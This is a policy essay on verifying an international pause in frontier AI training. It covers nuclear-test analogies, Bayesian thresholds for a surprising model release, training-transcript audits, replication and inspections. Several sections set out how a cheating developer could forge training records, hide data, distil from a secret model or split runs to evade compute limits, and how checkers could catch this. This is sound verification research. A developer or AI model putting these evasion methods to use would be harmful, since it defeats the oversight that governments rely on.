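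In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its explosions on site. On-site instruments reportedly measured the Soviet explosion at 115 and 122 kilotons. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated 113 kilotons from seismic waves, using a formula they had derived beforehand. On-site instruments reportedly measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, although American officials insisted it was below the treaty's limit. The treaty was ratified in December 1990, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits to the experiment's success.

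The American analysts had good measurements but an uncertain way of converting them into yields. They chose a conversion value that guarded against missing a violation, and as a result their government made doubtful accusations for years. A government that assumed slow software progress as a precaution would risk making similarly doubtful accusations against a rival AI developer.

But no calibration in AI would last as long. The rock under Kazakhstan hardly changes, so one well-measured explosion improves the estimates for all earlier and later tests nearby. Software improves every year and differs between companies, so a training run observed by inspectors would calibrate estimates for one company, perhaps for a few months. The uncertainty in AI is also larger. American officials put the uncertainty in their estimates of nuclear tests at a factor of two in either direction, with 95% confidence.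 Ho's range for a single year's software progress is a factor of five in either direction, with only 80% confidence.

Repeated tests also helped seismologists more than repeated releases would help an accuser. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that a 300-kiloton test had less than 1 chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kilotons or less, and that three such tests had roughly 1 chance in 64,000 of all doing so. The extra tests help because random errors differ from one test to the next. But if an accuser is wrong about the rate of software progress, every estimate is off in the same direction, so ten surprising models may show only that the accuser has the rate wrong. A developer can also test its model before release and hold back anything too impressive, while a country can't choose how large a nuclear explosion will look after setting it off.

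### The costs of false alarms and missed breaches

How high the probability of cheating must be before a government acts depends on the costs of two mistakes. In a false alarm, it punishes a rival that complied and ends a working pause. In a miss, it leaves a cheat alone and the rival gains a lead. Acting has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

where p is the probability of cheating, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the government should act above 50%. If losing the pause is nine times as bad as missing the breach, it should wait for 90%, and if missing the breach is nine times as bad, 10% is enough.

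In the example, a government that accepts Ho's forecast and its 44% should leave the pause only if a miss would be at least 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. On Scher's forecast, a miss would have to be about seven times as bad.

How much a missed breach matters depends on its size. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues use, a run at twice the limit adds about 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress by the best models at the pre-pause pace. A run at a hundred times the limit adds about 0.77 units, or 17 months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A government could reasonably overlook a possible breach at twice the limit and still demand an explanation for one at a hundred times the limit.

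American governments drew different conclusions about nuclear tests partly because they disagreed about how much harm an undetected violation would do. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty because an occasional undetected test above the limit would give Moscow little military advantage. By 1987 the Defense Department was arguing that violations of 300 to 450 kilotons did matter, since most Soviet intercontinental missiles now carried warheads in the 500-kiloton range. It also emphasized the upper end of the uncertainty, telling Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. The following year, the head of the American arms control agency explained that Washington had alleged "likely" violations because it could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. That reverses the burden of proof,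 since any state whose rival has poor instruments would be presumed guilty.

Leaving the pause over a breach that did not happen is usually harder to repair than missing a real one. A government that spends three months investigating a real breach loses that time but can still respond. Once it has left the pause, both sides resume training and have little reason to trust a new agreement. This favours a high standard of proof for leaving and a much lower one for investigating.

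The main objection is that a lead in AI could grow by itself. Scher and colleagues fear that once AI systems can automate AI research, they could produce far more capable systems within months or a few years. Three months might then be too long to wait. But ending the pause by mistake would free both countries to build such systems, so this danger raises F as well as M and doesn't clearly change the standard of proof.

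The formula also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. A rival that knows a government won't respond until a breach seems 90% likely may cheat up to that point, which raises the starting probability of a breach. The government can weaken that incentive by responding to weaker evidence, such as a surprising model, with measures short of abandoning the pause.

### Three rules for a surprising release

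The parties to a pause could agree beforehand how much weight to give a model that seems too capable for the threshold. The strictest rule would treat its release as a breach in itself. Nobody would have to estimate training compute, and a company that cheated could not profit openly from its model. But in the example, the rule would condemn an innocent developer in 56% of cases on Ho's forecast and 88% on Scher's. It would also punish lawful discoveries, which would give companies a reason to keep their best lawful models secret, and the other side would learn less about real software progress. The rule makes sense only if the parties have also agreed to a capability ban.

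A second rule would give the release no weight unless there were also physical signs of a secret training run, such as an undeclared data centre or a large unexplained use of power. This would protect developers from accusations that rest only on someone else's forecast, and stop a government from using every good foreign model as a pretext. However, small clusters of chips are hard to find, so a rival that hid them well could release any model without having to answer questions.

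Ignoring the release would also waste information, because it can strengthen the case when combined with physical evidence. Suppose intelligence services find an undeclared data centre, a discovery that is five times as likely if the rival cheated as if it didn't. The discovery alone raises the 5% suspicion to 21%. Together with the release, it raises it to 79% on Ho's forecast or 42% on Scher's, if the two pieces of evidence are independent. The discovery should count for less if the services searched for the site only because of the release and would have found something suspicious in most countries.

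The third rule would make a surprising release grounds for an inquiry, which requires much less certainty than leaving the pause. If an unnecessary inquiry does a tenth as much harm as missing a breach it would have uncovered, the formula justifies an inquiry when the probability of a breach is above 9%. Both forecasts in the example are above that.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a government could respond to ambiguous findings, such as anomalies in technical tests or inconclusive reports from whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence agencies. A surprising release is also an ambiguous finding. The government would first ask for clarification, then investigate the sites, staff or activities in doubt. If the doubt remained, it could ask for more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allowed. In extreme cases, it could demand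 that the rival switch off some or all of its AI computing during the investigation. The paper also suggests partial penalties, or penalties imposed with some probability, so that a rival cannot build up a serious violation from many ambiguous ones.

Testing a rival's models could also be a routine part of monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that countries might evaluate each other's models to check that capabilities are advancing slowly. But they list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. Better algorithms could explain a fast advance, so the advance alone cannot show that a rival broke the pause.

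An inquiry rule needs a fixed trigger, or a hostile government could demand an inquiry after every release and learn its rival's trade secrets from the answers. The trigger should also leave a margin for small breaches and errors in estimates. In the nuclear case, both sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that analysts should consider a violation likely only if they estimated a test's yield at about 180 to 190 kilotons or more. For AI, the parties could base the trigger on the efficiency gain a developer would have needed to build the model without breaking the pause, such as a hundredfold gain in one year, and handle smaller surprises through ordinary diplomatic questions.

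Some false alarms would remain. If a complying country's companies released 20 major models a year, and each had an independent 3.4% chance of setting off the trigger, there would be a 50% chance of at least one unnecessary inquiry that year. In practice the chances would be linked, because hardly any lawful models would set off the trigger if software progress were slow, but many would if it were fast. A run of inquiries that found no breach would be a good reason to raise the trigger.

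The inquiry rule is the best of the three for a plain compute threshold, because it uses a release as evidence without treating it as proof. Its value depends on how reliably innocent developers can clear themselves. Suppose innocent developers succeed 90% of the time and cheats 20% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds of cheating by eight, which raises Ho's 44% to 86% and Scher's 12% to 53%. Both are above 50%, so a government that considers the two mistakes equally bad could act without first settling how fast software progresses. If innocent developers could clear themselves only half the time, a failure would raise the probabilities to 55% and 19%, and the government's decision would again depend on which forecast it used.

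## How an accused developer could show it stayed below the limit

Outsiders cannot tell from a finished model how much data its developer trained it on, but the developer has files that could prove it. To clear itself, an accused developer would have to show that the run behind the released model stayed below the compute threshold and that no larger run contributed to the model. Researchers have worked out much of how to prove the size of a single run, but nobody has a comparably good way to prove that no other run took place.

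### Checking the record of one run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers keep a "training transcript" of each run. The transcript contains the training data in the order they were used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters that developers already routinely save at different points in a run.

A checker could use these files to repeat the whole run, but this would take as much compute as the original. According to Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, a government that did so routinely would need as much compute for its audits as every AI developer combined. The checker therefore repeats only samples:

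1. Before training, the developer gives the checker a hash of the data, code and settings. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the contents, but any change to the file produces a different hash.
2. The developer trains the model, saves checkpoints and hands over their hashes too.
3. When a dispute arises, the developer loads the files into a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The checker confirms that the files match the hashes.
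4. The checker picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, trains the model from the earlier one on the recorded data, and measures how far the result is from the later one. Chips introduce small random differences, so the two need only match approximately.
5. The checker adds up the compute. C ≈ 6ND now rests on a number of tokens that someone other than the developer has tested.

The simplest way for a dishonest developer to forge a transcript is to claim that the finished parameters were the random starting values and that no training took place. Choi and colleagues block this by calculating both the starting values and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character in one document changes both, so a developer has no known practical way to work backwards from a finished model to a false dataset that would produce it.

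They also found a way to test whether the model was really trained on the recorded data. A language model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. If a checkpoint shows no advantage on the text that supposedly came just before it, the developer probably made up that part of the record. Testing 1% of the data this way would take about 1.3% of the compute of the original run, not counting any repeated training.

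Under a pause, however, a cheating developer would want to leave data out of the transcript to make the run look smaller. The low-compute test can't detect this because the checker doesn't have the missing text, but repeating a segment of the run can. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to a segment of web text, and the repeated segment ended measurably far from the reported checkpoint.

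A developer that had hidden two thirds of its data evenly throughout the run would therefore probably fail on the first segment the checker tried. If it instead hid all of that data in a tenth of the segments, each of these would contain 21 times the declared data, and the parameters would probably change suspiciously fast there. Even a checker that ignored this clue and repeated 22 segments at random would hit at least one false segment about 90% of the time. If the run had 1,000 segments, this would take 2.2% of the original compute, or 3.5% with the low-compute test included. For a run at the Scher draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, 160 H100s could run both tests in two to three days.

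Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. This hardly matters if the accusation is a hundredfold violation, but it would matter for a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose reported pre-training compute was only 3% below 10²⁵ FLOP.

The experiments were also very small by current standards. The main model had 124 million parameters and trained on 8.8 billion tokens, using about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the Scher limit. The method also requires the developer to fix its data in advance, which is impossible in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training text during training. The method could have checked V3's pre-training but not the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1.

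Baker and colleagues, who included this check in a wider design in 2025, describe a subtler forgery. A developer could submit "training" code that only copies prepared values from the data into the model, so a repeated segment would match perfectly. They suggest that the checker require code with the normal structure of a training program and test whether the checkpoints improve at a normal rate. They regard all these defences as rules of thumb that a new attack might defeat.

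A developer could also present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended and each below the threshold. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from verifiably random weights. That would rule out further training of existing models, so an agreement that allowed such training would have to count the compute from all earlier runs toward a model's total.

This works only if the developer was keeping records and hashes before it was accused, so an agreement would need to require them from its first day. The trusted cluster would also need chips like those of the accused, which for some Chinese developers means Huawei's. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends using the American-Chinese dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. One simple and useful measure would be for companies to deposit hashes of their finished models just before a pause. A company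 that later released one of those models could then prove that the model was older than the pause.

### Runs outside the record

A developer could have a flawless record of one run and still have done another in secret. Shavit concedes that a company can't prove it has trained no other models just by disclosing its transcripts.

The secret run could even explain why the recorded one was so efficient. A developer could train a hidden model with 10²⁶ FLOP, have it write many worked solutions, and use them to train a second model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP. If the developer released only the second model, every sampled segment would match the record and the recorded compute would total less than 10²⁴ FLOP, even though much of the model's ability came from a run that used 100 times the limit.

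To catch this, the checker has to find out where the data came from. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer trace a random sample of its data to a public collection, an outside supplier, or the program that generated it. If a model wrote the text, the checker could run that model and see whether it produces the same text. A developer with a secret model would have to pass its output off as something else, perhaps by planting it in a public dataset or persuading a supplier to vouch for it. It could also attribute the text to a foreign company's model, and the checker could then disprove the claim only with that company's logs. An admission of distillation, which could innocently explain a surprising model, could therefore also be used to hide a secret one.

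The alternative is to show that the developer had no computing left over for another run. The checker counts the hours for which the developer's chips were running and subtracts those that verified work explains:

chip-hours explained = operations in the verified work / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

The number of chip-hours a training run needs depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves. An H800 can perform at most about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At 23% utilisation, V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2.66 million chip-hours, which is what DeepSeek reported for pre-training. But a checker who believed that competent engineers would reach 40% would accept only 1.53 million. At that utilisation, the chips could have performed about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the other 1.1 million hours, enough for a second run at more than twice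 the Scher limit. DeepSeek's low utilisation has a plausible technical explanation, but a cheating developer could offer the same one. Baker and colleagues say utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware, and suggest measuring the chips' power use as well.

Their design is for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 2,000 H100s perform about 10²⁵ operations in two months. The design might therefore work for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a forbidden run just above 10²⁴ FLOP could fall within its margin of error.

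Shavit proposes that each chip save a hash of the parameters in its memory about once every ten days, as evidence of what it was used for. Inspectors would examine chips at random, and the owner would have to produce a transcript of the training that led to the saved hashes. For an owner with 100,000 chips and a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP, Shavit calculates that about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of twice that size within a month of its end. The number of inspections is inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 7,600 a year.

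Those odds apply only to chips that the inspectors know about. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use when Shavit wrote, many without the necessary security features, and smuggled chips are not on any register. Scher and Thiergart also think it would be hard to build a computing facility that both governments trust. For now, a developer could probably come close to proving the size of its declared pre-training run, but its claim that there was no other run would depend on how well the other side could track chips.

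### Repeating the claimed method

If a developer attributes its surprising model to a more efficient method, a trusted team could test that claim by using the method to train its own model within the compute threshold, then comparing the two models on held-out benchmarks. This is too expensive for routine checks but cheap enough for a single dispute. Repeating the training of DeepSeek's V3, for example, would cost about $5.6 million by the company's own figures.

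A successful replication shows that the efficiency gain is real. The accuser can no longer argue that known methods would have needed a forbidden amount of compute, so its suspicion should fall back to roughly where it stood before the release. Some suspicion should remain because, as with the reproductions of R1, success shows only that the developer could have built its model this way. The developer might have discovered the method in forbidden experiments, or after it had already trained the model with more compute than the limit allowed.

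If the developer gives the replication team data written by a secret model, the replication will succeed because of that model rather than the claimed method. A team that collects its own data avoids this problem but may fail even if the method works, since good data seem to account for much of the progress in efficiency. It would be best to try both, because if the method worked only with the developer's data, the checker would know to investigate where those data came from.

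A failed replication is harder to interpret, because written descriptions leave out much of what engineers know, and the team may choose poor settings or have the wrong chips. An honest developer could reduce these risks by sending its own engineers to help. If the replication still failed with the developer's engineers, code and data, the developer would need a convincing explanation. Small trial runs would be cheaper, but a failed one would be weak evidence, because Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements barely show at small scale.

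The developer would have to reveal its method, which is its most valuable secret, possibly to its main rival. To protect it, the team could work inside a sealed cluster and report only the final scores. But a team that isn't allowed to understand the method can hardly gather suitable data for it, so this secrecy makes it harder to rule out a secret teacher model.

Replication could also damage the pause. Barnett explains that as methods improve, governments must lower the threshold to keep out equally capable models, and eventually small unmonitored clusters can train them. If a method made training a hundred times more efficient, a developer would need only 10²² FLOP for a model that used to take 10²⁴. By the calculation in the Scher draft, 16 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. If a replication cleared the developer, more people would know how to get around the limit. The parties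 would therefore have good reason to keep the team small, perhaps by recruiting it from a third country, and to agree beforehand on how far a confirmed gain should lower the threshold.

### Inspectors and evaluators inside the laboratory

Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments could verify a slowdown without any new technology. Their article, in the online magazine AI Frontiers, proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could visit data centres, question employees and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. AI agents would help them search the files. Choussat and Khoja point out that AI companies already log their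 experiments, and say that most also record their employees' screens and keystrokes.

This would fill several of the gaps in training records. Inspectors could follow reinforcement learning as it happened, and old messages and job logs might reveal where a suspicious dataset came from. A developer that cheated would have to forge months of consistent messages as well as the training files, and many people would have to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3. They also warn that a state could confine a secret project to a small, closely watched group, and that automation may let projects run with fewer people.

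Inspectors at a company would not see a project run elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja would look for hidden projects by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips each side declares, and then studying satellite images and electricity use. But sales records don't show where a chip went after a smuggler bought it. If the estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China is even roughly right, many chips would be unaccounted for on the first day.

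The obvious objection to the proposal is that inspection would enable espionage. Choussat and Khoja reply that it would change little, because AI companies' secrets already leak through staff who change jobs, published research, bribery and hacking. They don't estimate how much leaks, and if each government already knew that much about the other's laboratories, it would probably know about a secret run and would hardly need inspectors. Stealing an occasional secret also gives a rival much less of an advantage than permanent permission to read everything.

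They compare their plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. The comparison fits counting chips better than reading code, because an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, but someone who reads a company's training code learns how to train its models.

Amodei proposed a less intrusive arrangement in September 2026. Each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, the kind of continuous access employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. The arrangement follows the example of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for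 its competitors.

Embedded evaluators would already be in place when a dispute began, so they could report from their own observation whether a company had carried out a large run. But their reports would be useful only to the extent that the accuser trusted them. Beijing would have little reason to accept an American organisation's assurance about an American company, especially since METR had to let OpenAI's staff approve what it published about GPT-5.6 Sol. Amodei's evaluators would mainly help a government supervise its own companies. To convince a rival government, the team would need members chosen by that government, which would bring back the espionage problem.

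### When an accused state refuses

Barnett expects that states may refuse to admit inspectors to some of the most important sites, such as military data centres and classified research programmes. A refusal would be a problem even if nothing forbidden were happening there, because the other side would still need to confirm that. Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, but Barnett doubts that today's leaders would agree to similar access for AI.

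Satellite images, supply records and studies of a site's power supply could partly replace visits. Power, for example, limits how many chips a site can run. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a 1-megawatt site can run about 500 Blackwells. At the speed implied by Unemployment Labs' estimate for V4 Pro, these could perform roughly 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Checking the power supply could therefore help show that a small military site stayed below a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not a limit of 10²⁴, which the site could exceed within the year.

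Shavit thinks refusing to cooperate would itself be a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. Baker and colleagues say a checker could presume a violation after a refusal, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. How much a refusal proves depends on how often an innocent state would also refuse, which varies greatly with the request. The table uses invented chances of refusal and starts from the suspicions of 44% and 12% that a surprising release produced under Ho's and Scher's forecasts of software progress.

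| What the state refuses | Chance that a cheat refuses | Chance that an innocent state refuses | Suspicion rises from 44% to | Suspicion rises from 12% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to its military data centres | 90% | 60% | 54% | 17% |
| A sealed check of training records, which it had agreed to in advance | 60% | 5% | 90% | 62% |

Refusing to let foreign inspectors into a military site is weak evidence of a violation, because almost any state might do so. Backing out of a promised sealed check is stronger evidence, because the check reveals little beyond whether the records are genuine and so gives an innocent state few reasons to refuse. A state that cheated might still agree to the check, hoping that forged records would pass.

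The accuser's conduct also affects what a refusal means. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if one side denied access, the other could slow that side's AI development through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Such threats might persuade a state to admit inspectors, but they also give an innocent state a reason to refuse, because inspectors would learn where its data centres are and how they work, which could help the other side plan an attack. And a government that would not accept the same inspection itself can conclude very little from a rival's refusal.

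Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement can make refusing a check a breach of procedure in its own right, whatever the state may be hiding. This avoids some of the guesswork, because the other side could respond to the refusal without claiming to have proved a secret run. For this to be fair, the agreement would have to list the required checks in advance and let a state offer a substitute for the most sensitive sites, such as power records in place of a visit. A state would then break the agreement if it rejected both a required check and its substitute, but not if it rejected only a new and more intrusive demand.
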